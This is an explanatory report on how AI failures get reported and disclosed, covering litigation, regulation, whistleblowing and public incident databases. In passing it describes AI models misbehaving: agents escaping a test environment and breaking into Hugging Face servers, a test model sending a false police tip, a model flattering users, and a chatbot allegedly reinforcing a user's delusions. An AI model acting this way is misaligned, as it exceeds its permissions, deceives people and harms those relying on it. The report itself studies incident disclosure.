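An AI company's lawyers have similar reasons for caution, though none of the interviews was about AI failures. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance for developers on incidents that occur while they train and test advanced AI agents. According to Hoefer, the agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. If AI companies take the same legal advice as hacked companies, many will hesitate to write those reports.

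### Reputation

A company can suffer for disclosing a failure even if nobody sues. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic had noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer recounts that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. A developer that never checked its logs would have had nothing to disclose. Unless the public knows how many interactions a company checked, it can't tell whether a company that reports many failures has a worse product or is looking harder.

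Silence has risks too. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, argues in *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* that hidden breaches tend to come out eventually, often at the expense of consumers and more responsible companies. That's a good reason to disclose a failure many people have already seen, such as the GPT-4o update that flattered users. It's a weaker reason to disclose the warfarin error, since anyone reading the signed note would probably assume the doctor had mistyped.

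### What employees can say

Employees often know about a failure before anyone outside the company does, but they can lose a lot by speaking up. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, putting nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns.

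US law mostly protects private-sector whistleblowers who report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and deploying a model that drops decimal points may not be illegal. California's SB 53 protects some warnings about lawful conduct at the largest AI developers, but only if the danger is catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably not protect an engineer who worked on transcription quality and wanted to report the warfarin fault.

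Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would lower the bar for whistleblower protection to a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Laws of this kind protect people who warn the authorities or their own managers, but they don't entitle an engineer to send an analysis of the fault to another developer with the same problem.

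OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in autumn 2026 shows how unclear the rules can be even when a company has invited outsiders in. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) repeats the newspaper's account that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled such information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

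Two of the three dismissed employees, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

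Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, they write that they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They say OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. They say Balesni, in separate work with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang, by their account, had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting, asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. They also deny leaking to the press. OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI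 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI hasn't published its specific reasons for dismissing the three, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The company has legitimate grounds for controlling what information leaves an investigation, since details of a break-in can help other attackers. The three also have an interest in how people see their dismissal, and that applies to their claim that it has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Still, an employee who can't tell which conversations with an outside investigator are allowed has good reason to say less. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account is true.

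### When the author pays and everyone benefits

These deterrents can keep a company quiet even when sharing would be worthwhile overall. In a hypothetical example, ten developers sell models that write clinic notes, and one discovers why its model drops decimal points. Publishing a report would be worth $0.5 million to each of the ten, or $5 million in total, because the other nine could avoid the fault and the publishing company would get suggestions from their engineers. But legal risk, lost sales and staff time would cost the publishing company $3 million.

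The ten developers would each gain $0.5 million, for a total of $5 million, and together come out $2 million ahead. But the author would gain $0.5 million and pay $3 million, a net loss of $2.5 million, so it does not share the failure.

More generally, if each of *n* developers gains *b* from a report that costs its author *c*, the report benefits the group when *nb* > *c*. The author volunteers it only when *b* > *c*. If silence carries an expected penalty *P*, the author publishes when *b* + *P* > *c*. A government could therefore reduce the cost of publishing, raise the cost of silence, or do some of each:

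| | Cost of publishing | Expected penalty for silence | Author's result if it publishes | Author's result if it stays silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $3.0m | None | −$2.5m | $0 | Silence |
| Legal protection | $0.4m | None | +$0.1m | $0 | Publish |
| Penalty | $3.0m | $2.6m | −$2.5m | −$2.6m | Publish |
| Some of both | $1.5m | $1.2m | −$1.0m | −$1.2m | Publish |

Legal protection alone works only if it cuts the developer's cost of sharing a failure below $0.5 million. A penalty alone works only if its expected value, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is above $2.5 million. If regulators discover one hidden failure in four, the fine has to exceed $10 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which wouldn't change this developer's decision even if the state caught every violation.

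The other nine developers could also pay for the report. If each contributed $0.3 million, the author would receive $2.7 million, enough to cover its net loss, and each contributor would still be $0.2 million better off. But they would have to agree to pay before they had read it, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

A promise to take turns has a similar problem. If all ten developers published one such report a year, each would gain $5 million from the ten reports, and publishing its own would cost it $3 million, for a net gain of $2 million. A developer that read the other nine reports and published nothing would gain $4.5 million.

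Real companies don't know these figures in advance, and they choose how much to put in a report as well as whether to publish one. A penalty for not publishing may lead a company to write a report that satisfies the regulator but is too vague for anyone to learn from. Legal protection gives a company less reason to be vague, but part of the $3 million could be compensation for patients whom the fault injured, and they lose that money if the protection keeps evidence from them.

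Schwarcz and colleagues try to avoid this by combining two rules for cybersecurity. The law would keep investigators' work confidential whether or not a lawyer had hired them, and require the hacked company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the vendor in the warfarin case could write a frank internal report about the missing decimal point without having to give all of it to the patient's lawyer. The vendor would still have to hand over the transcript, the logs and whatever analysis the law specified.

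## Can courts and regulators force the data out?

US road-safety law already makes carmakers hand over some AI failure data. In 2021 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA already had the power to make any person file reports or answer questions, so it did not need a new law or a lawsuit.

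The order covers two kinds of product. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while a human driver stays alert and responsible. Automated driving systems, such as the software in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving, though often only in certain places or conditions. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), 106 companies must report, including carmakers, equipment suppliers and robotaxi operators. They must report a crash only if it happened on a public road and the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

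The current deadlines come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver-assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
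| Lesser damage, if the vehicle crashed alone or hit something | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Near miss with no impact | No report | No report |

The reporting period starts when the company receives notice of the crash. A news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified the allegation. Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. These penalties are a much stronger threat than those in California's SB 53, which are capped at $1 million.

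The 2025 amendment mostly reduced the paperwork. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline for some crashes, stopped asking for monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and added the $1,000 threshold. It now expects about 3,700 crash reports a year for driver-assistance systems and 5,400 for automated driving systems. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

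NHTSA uses the reports as an early warning, and it can open an investigation and demand more information when a crash looks worrying. It therefore declined in 2026 to add near misses or mileage to its reporting order, on the grounds that they would increase the burden or change the programme's focus. Without mileage, the reports can't be used to calculate crashes per mile. They also favour companies that know less about their own cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that has to wait for owners to call.

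### What Tesla and Waymo let the public see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. A company can ask it to withhold, as confidential business information, the three fields that would help most in finding a cause: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. If the company files the request properly, those fields stay hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on it.

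Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crash reports, about 85% of the industry's total, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (updated October 2026). Tesla withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Tesla's share doesn't show that its cars are more dangerous, because its customers probably drive more miles with these systems than other carmakers' customers do, and its cars send back more data.

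Reporters at Electrek have tried to work out what happened in the fatal crashes by matching redacted reports to police and press accounts. They convert the time in a report to local time, compare the time, city, vehicle and death with those accounts, and check that no other crash that month fits. By mid-October they had confirmed nine matches. Local news in Moraine, Ohio, had described the vehicle that killed a motorcyclist only as a sedan, but Tesla's report showed that it was a Model X with driver assistance engaged. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further cases. None of these matches proves that the software caused the crash, since a driver may have overridden it or another vehicle may have been at fault, but the narratives might show whether it did.

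Tesla's robotaxi crashes show how much narratives can change the impression a crash count gives. For months Tesla was the only robotaxi operator to withhold every narrative, but in spring 2026 it released all 17 it had filed. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* found that many made the company look better than the count alone had. In some, other drivers had run into Teslas stopped at red lights and stop signs. But in two, after the software had stopped, a remote operator had taken over and driven the car into a fence or a barricade.

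By September 2026 the total had reached 43, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by an analyst critical of Tesla. Remote operators were driving in five of those crashes. In two of the five, Tesla mentioned the remote operator only in the narrative and not in the field meant for recording one. Anyone sorting the database by its coded fields would have attributed those two crashes to the software.

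Waymo publishes its crash narratives. In one from September 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Atlanta when another car pulled into its lane and hit it from behind. The public version shows who hit whom, but it leaves out the street names, the exact day and what the software was doing. The software's behavior hardly matters when the car is stopped, but it would in a more complicated crash.

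Waymo's record isn't fully open either. Its cars have repeatedly driven past school buses stopped with their lights flashing. The order doesn't require a report if the car hits nothing, and NHTSA's first investigation followed a video from Atlanta. Waymo had already installed a fix when it recalled the software in December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is hidden, so readers can't tell whether "most" means six or sixty. The recall at least made the fault public, so other developers could check their own cars for it.

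In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla argues that the extra data NHTSA requested on eight crashes would show competitors what its software can do, which data its cars record and how it investigates incidents. That argument is plausible for a technical file but much weaker for a two-sentence account of a crash, since Tesla's competitors publish longer ones and Tesla now publishes them for its own robotaxis. While a confidentiality claim stands, NHTSA can't share the withheld details even with state governments, some of which have to decide whether the cars may operate on their roads.

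### Benavides v. Tesla

Lawsuits can uncover data that regulators never publish. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he looked down for a phone he had dropped. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at more than 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

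The families sued Tesla. They wanted a file the company calls a collision snapshot, which would show what the car's cameras had detected before the impact. Tesla said it didn't have the file. The plaintiffs turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data, according to The Washington Post.

The two sides argued at length over how to examine the car's computer. According to the hacker, one suggestion was to switch it on, update it and see what happened. That could have destroyed the evidence, because a computer typically deletes a file by marking its space as free, and the contents survive only until something overwrites them. In October 2024 the hacker instead worked from a forensic copy, on a laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the Post's account of the search,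 reports that within minutes he found the data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

Tesla's lawyer said the company had believed it didn't have the data. He also called the data "an amazingly helpful piece of information", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) draws on the trial transcripts to accuse Tesla of deliberate concealment. The recovery proves that Tesla's statement was wrong, but it doesn't show whether Tesla was dishonest or searched poorly.

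The hacker used the data to make a video of what he said were Autopilot's detections and its planned path straight through the Tahoe. Tesla argued that McGee was to blame because he was distracted and had his foot on the accelerator. With the snapshot, the families could also ask how the software had used what the cameras detected.

In August 2025 the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned Tesla a third of the blame, making its share about $42.5 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. In its discussion of the punitive award, Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data, though jurors don't have to explain their reasons. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused Tesla's request to throw out the verdict.

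The families succeeded partly because a physical computer survived the crash. The patient in the warfarin case has no such device to take to a hacker, because the records are on other organisations' servers and may already be gone.

### The ChatGPT logs

The largest court-ordered disclosure of chatbot records came from a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced them. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order overrode the 30-day deletion schedule for consumer accounts and ordinary API customers. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no logs to keep. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended that September, but it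 had to keep those it had already saved.

The next dispute was over which conversations the publishers could read. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million consumer conversations. OpenAI had picked them at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024 and was de-identifying them. It objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that a spokesperson, citing OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the order ignored longstanding privacy standards. OpenAI offered to search the sample for conversations involving the publishers' work and hand over only those.

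Wang rejected the objection. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she thought OpenAI hadn't shown a risk to users' privacy, given the de-identification and a court order restricting who could see the logs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text.

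OpenAI's privacy objection has some merit. Chat text is hard to de-identify, and the people who wrote it had no say in the matter. But the search OpenAI proposed would have removed most of the sample's value, because a search finds only the failures, and calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of chats. The logs from before the filter could similarly show how often the fault occurred before OpenAI tried to fix it.

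Families of people who have died can struggle to get even a single conversation. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, his parents found his exchanges with ChatGPT on his phone and quoted them at length when they sued OpenAI. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's delusions that she was plotting against him. The estate had the excerpts he had posted online, but according to its complaint, OpenAI had declined to provide the full history.

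Adams had no account or contract with OpenAI, and the conversations were Soelberg's personal data. A company has decent reasons not to give a user's chats to anyone who asks, even after a death. But withholding them meant that OpenAI could read the whole record while the estate had to write its complaint from the parts Soelberg chose to publish. Such a plaintiff needs a court to order disclosure, and must first make a convincing enough case without the unpublished chats.

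### The EU's presumption against companies that withhold evidence

The EU has tried to make that easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, so many lawsuits will follow the old law for some years.

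Under the new rules, an injured person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see a document. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

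Suppose the warfarin patient lives in Germany and the hospital bought its scribe in 2027. The patient has a signed note for 10 mg, a pharmacy record and a hospital report of the bleed. That may be enough for a court to order the vendor to produce the transcript and the model's raw output. If the vendor refuses, the court will presume the scribe defective. The court must also presume, without further proof from the patient, that the defect caused the bleed if the harm is typical of the defect, as bleeding would be after a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner.

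The duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A vendor that deleted the transcript on its normal schedule, before anyone complained, could argue that it has nothing to disclose and so hasn't breached the duty. The patient could then rely on another rule. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, particularly because it is technically complex, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the patient shows to be likely. National courts will have to decide how much difficulty is excessive.

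US federal courts limit the penalties for losing electronic records. A company must take reasonable steps to preserve evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. If it doesn't and the evidence is lost, a judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the company only after finding that the company meant to keep it from the other side. Carelessness can lead to milder measures. A company that deletes everything after 30 days, before it has reason to expect a claim, has normally broken no rule.

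### State subpoenas

State attorneys general can demand records without first filing a lawsuit. On 3 August 2026 Alabama and 14 other states asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in. On 24 August Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation under consumer-protection law and issued a subpoena, which a court can enforce. Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026) stresses that the state hadn't found that OpenAI broke the law.

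Nearly four weeks later, Knowles (2026) reported in *Katherine Robertson* that OpenAI still hadn't provided everything the state wanted. That is one side's account, because the complaint came from Robertson, Marshall's longtime chief counsel. Companies also often negotiate over the scope of a subpoena. Consumer-protection law is an awkward way to learn about an escaped AI agent. It lets the state ask whether OpenAI misled or mistreated consumers, and an investigator may have little use for the technical details that other developers need.

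### How much anyone else learns

Winning access to data usually doesn't make it public. US judges often issue protective orders, which let the other side's lawyers and experts use confidential material only for that lawsuit. If one in 100,000 of the 20 million ChatGPT conversations contained dangerous medical advice, the sample would include 200 examples. The publishers' experts are looking for copied articles, and even if they noticed the dangerous advice, they couldn't send it to doctors or other developers. Without the protective order, though, Judge Wang might well have refused to release the conversations. Legal privilege also keeps much of a company's own analysis of a failure from the plaintiffs.

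Settlements often end a case before the evidence comes out at trial. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla settled with his family in April 2024, just as the trial was due to start, and kept the amount confidential. The public already had an explanation of the crash because the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, had published its findings in 2020. No equivalent agency investigates chatbot cases. In January 2026 Character.AI, which runs a service for talking to invented characters, and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits brought by families of young users who had died or come to harm. They didn't disclose the terms, and no jury examined the companies' internal records. Families have good reason to accept a fair offer rather than spend years in court so that other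 people can learn from the evidence.

Benavides went to trial, so more of its evidence became public. Other carmakers can read the plaintiffs' main criticisms of the design. According to Marquette University Law School's summary, these were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to make them pay attention. In a webinar covered in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), a speaker advised lawyers on preserving vehicle data when a driver blames the car. Families who sue Tesla in future can ask for the collision snapshot by name.

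## What do the public AI incident databases contain?

Anyone can look up AI failures in free public databases, without a lawsuit or a subpoena. Most entries come from the news, so they usually have more detail about what happened to people than about what went wrong in the software.

The best-known public database is the AI Incident Database. Sean McGregor, an AI researcher, began work on it in late 2018, and a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit an article, court filing or social media post through a web form. An editor decides whether it describes a specific event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, and whether the database already covers that event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from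 123 named contributors. Most contributors read about an incident and send in the article. The most prolific are current or former editors of the database, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

In this database, an incident is an event and a report is one published account of it. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear spray in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One article's headline gives 54 workers treated and another's gives 24 sent to hospital, but both articles belong to the same incident. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, or about five reports per incident. Some incidents had only one report and one had 58, so the number of reports largely reflects press coverage.

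A count of incidents can also mislead, because incidents vary widely in size. The database counts a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims as one incident, the same as a scam that used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy on one couple in Florida.

In mid-November 2026, the newest incident on the AI Incident Database's front page was number 1828, which is roughly the total number of incidents in the database.

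### The other collections

The OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, runs a larger and more automated collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It listed about 19,660 entries in early December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September. A news service groups articles about the same event, and a language model classifies the event as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet) or neither. AI also writes a summary, labels the industry and the type of harm, and explains the classification.

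This process covers a lot of news quickly, but it makes mistakes. On 4 December the monitor had two entries for the same fall in Bitcoin's price, set off by investors' fears about AI and encryption. Another entry that day was a warning from Bill Gates to the US Congress, which the software classed as a hazard. It classed a romance scam against an 81-year-old Taiwanese man as an incident, although the OECD's definition requires harm and bank staff had stopped him from losing any money. Mengesha and colleagues add that articles about the same event can become separate entries if they are published more than four days apart.

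*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts 9,001 distinct incidents across three databases from January 2016 to early September 2026, after removing hazards and merging duplicates. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor, and 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) combined. Both of these databases take public submissions, have editors review them and let anyone use the data for free.

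The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database and adds none of its own. It sorts them by attributes such as the type of risk, the severity of the harm and whether someone caused it deliberately. To test this, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human reviewers on 10 incidents. The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers clarified one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the reviewers' joint decisions at least as well as the reviewers had first agreed with each other. But the researchers developed the new instructions on the same 10 incidents, so the result probably overstates the model's performance.

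The other two collections focus more on security. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) catalogues weaknesses in AI models and datasets, whether or not they have harmed anyone. A test showing that an AI medical scribe drops decimal points would fit better there than in an incident database. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, launched AI Incident Sharing in 2024. Organisations send MITRE reports of attacks on AI systems and of other incidents, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with trusted contributors. AI Incident Sharing is therefore closer to the confidential exchanges that companies use in cybersecurity than to a public database.

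### A bus in Toyooka

Incident 1825 in the AI Incident Database concerns a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026. The report attached to it is a notice from the city, which gives more detail than many news stories do. An engineer who wanted to prevent the same crash in another bus would still be missing most of the evidence:

| | What the entry records | What an engineer would still need |
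|---|---|---|
| **Event** | The bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left and hit the wall | The sensor data and the path the software planned |
| **Time and place** | 11:31 a.m., next to the Motoyakushi bus stop | The bus's speed and the map it was using |
| **People** | Six passengers, an operator and a safety officer, with no injuries | Whether anyone on board took the controls |
| **System** | A ROii bus from Autonomous a2z | The software version and recent changes to it |
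| **Cause** | Unknown, under investigation | The investigators' findings |
| **Use** | The service had begun that day | How often such buses pass oncoming vehicles safely |

The bus might have failed to detect the wall, or detected it and misjudged the gap. These faults need different repairs, and the notice is consistent with both. Toyooka promised to announce the cause. If it does, someone can submit the announcement as a second report.

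The AI Incident Database began tagging public responses from developers and deployers in 2023, partly to obtain more technical detail. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of the incidents added since the tagging began had such a response by March 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their study.

Public documents can be enough to learn from a failure when official investigators have published detailed findings. Richards and colleagues point to Carl Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae relied on such findings to identify 24 sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the organisation behind it.

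### Linking new reports to known incidents

When a new article reaches the AI Incident Database, an editor has to work out whether it describes an incident already in the database. Russo and colleagues tested whether software could help, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from an October 2024 copy of the database. They used three-quarters of the data for training and the rest for validation and testing.

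Their software converts the title and text of each report into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that Anthropic's Clio uses to group conversations. It does the same for every incident, then ranks the incidents by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely each incident's embedding points in the same direction as the report's.

On 475 test reports, the best model put the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98.2% of the time and among its top ten 99.0% of the time. A standard keyword search put it in the top three 58.4% of the time. With titles alone instead of the full text, the best model's figure fell to 77.2%.

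More training data improved accuracy, though less steadily than the study's summary suggests. In a separate test that added training reports in date order, top-three accuracy rose from 92.1% with 571 reports to 95.3% with 2,855, but dipped to 88.3% in between.

With such a tool, an editor could check three suggestions instead of searching hundreds of incidents. The AI Incident Database's editors already had a neural network that suggested matches in 2022. Russo and colleagues did not test their version in the editors' daily work. It also ranks only existing incidents, so when an article describes a new event, an editor still has to reject every suggestion.

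More importantly for engineers, the software groups accounts of the same event, which is a different problem from grouping events with the same cause. It would probably link two articles about the warfarin overdose. But unless the articles explained the fault, it couldn't reliably link that overdose to one in another hospital where a different scribe dropped a decimal point for the same reason.

### What the news leaves out

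Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of conditions that a failure must meet before it enters a database. In the warfarin case, somebody would first have to notice the wrong dose and realise that the scribe had caused it. A record of the error would have to survive and reach someone willing to report it. The database would have to pick up that report, and the event would have to meet its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining failures met each of these six conditions in turn, only one in 64 would be included.

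The failures that reach the databases tend to be sudden, dramatic and obviously related to AI. A robotaxi crash in San Francisco is likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The harm could continue for years without any one victim having the money to sue or any journalist noticing the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, identifies growing dependence on a chatbot as another harm that rarely produces a single event to report.

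Coverage by country depends heavily on where editors look. The AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he found these incidents after reports of fake election videos prompted him to search the local press and work backwards. Earlier in the year, he had searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites for incidents that English-language media had missed. These searches improve the collection, but they also show how much could be missing for countries that nobody has searched.

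Incidents can be added years after they happen. The same batch includes Google's failure to send urgent earthquake warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023, so a chart of new entries by month would show that failure in 2026. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that delays of weeks or months make the databases a poor tool for emergencies.

The public databases contain few near misses. The AI Incident Database includes some, such as a Zoox robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic, so *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) goes too far in claiming that incident databases don't track them at all. But a near miss usually becomes news only if it happens in public or somebody chooses to disclose it. A pharmacist's correction of a tenfold dose before the patient leaves the counter wouldn't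 normally make the news.

The mixture of incidents also limits what engineers can learn. The two largest groups in the May–July batch were scams and impersonation, with 27 incident numbers, and political influence, with 25. In many of these cases the software did what its user wanted, so no bug explains the harm. According to MIT, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, while the share attributed in its tracker to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. That share could have fallen without AI products becoming more reliable, because a large increase in deepfake scams would reduce it even if the number of malfunctions was rising.

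### Why the counts can't rank products

News organisations often use the databases to show how fast AI harms are growing. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. The database doesn't record how much people used AI, so the figures can't show whether AI became more dangerous per use.

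Even with a denominator, the comparison needs one more number, the share of failures that somebody reports. If a product has *N* uses, fails at a rate *f* per use, and a share *q* of its failures reaches the database, the expected number of reported failures is

*R* = *N* × *f* × *q*, so *f* = *R* / (*N* × *q*).

In an invented example, product A has 40 reported failures in 20 million uses, or 2 per million, and product B has 10 in 1 million uses, or 10 per million. Each failure is reported at most once, so B's reported rate is five times as high. But A is a medical scribe whose mistakes look like a doctor's typing errors, and only 2% of them are reported. B is a delivery robot that gets stuck in busy streets, and people report 50% of its failures.

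| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 20 million | 1 million |
| Reported failures | 40 | 10 |
| Reported failures per million uses | 2 | 10 |
| Share of failures reported | 2% | 50% |
| Actual failures | 2,000 | 20 |
| Actual failures per million uses | 100 | 20 |

A is actually five times worse than B. B appears five times worse because people report its failures at 25 times the rate of A's. With the same apparent gap, any reporting ratio above five would mean A is worse. The public databases supply *R*, but researchers have to get *N* from the company and estimate *q* some other way, for example by checking a random sample of notes against recordings.

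Trends for a single product are safer because *q* cancels out if it stays the same from year to year, but it may change. Trout and colleagues point out that greater public interest in AI brings more reports, while failures attract less coverage once they become routine. They suspect that growing underreporting is the stronger effect.

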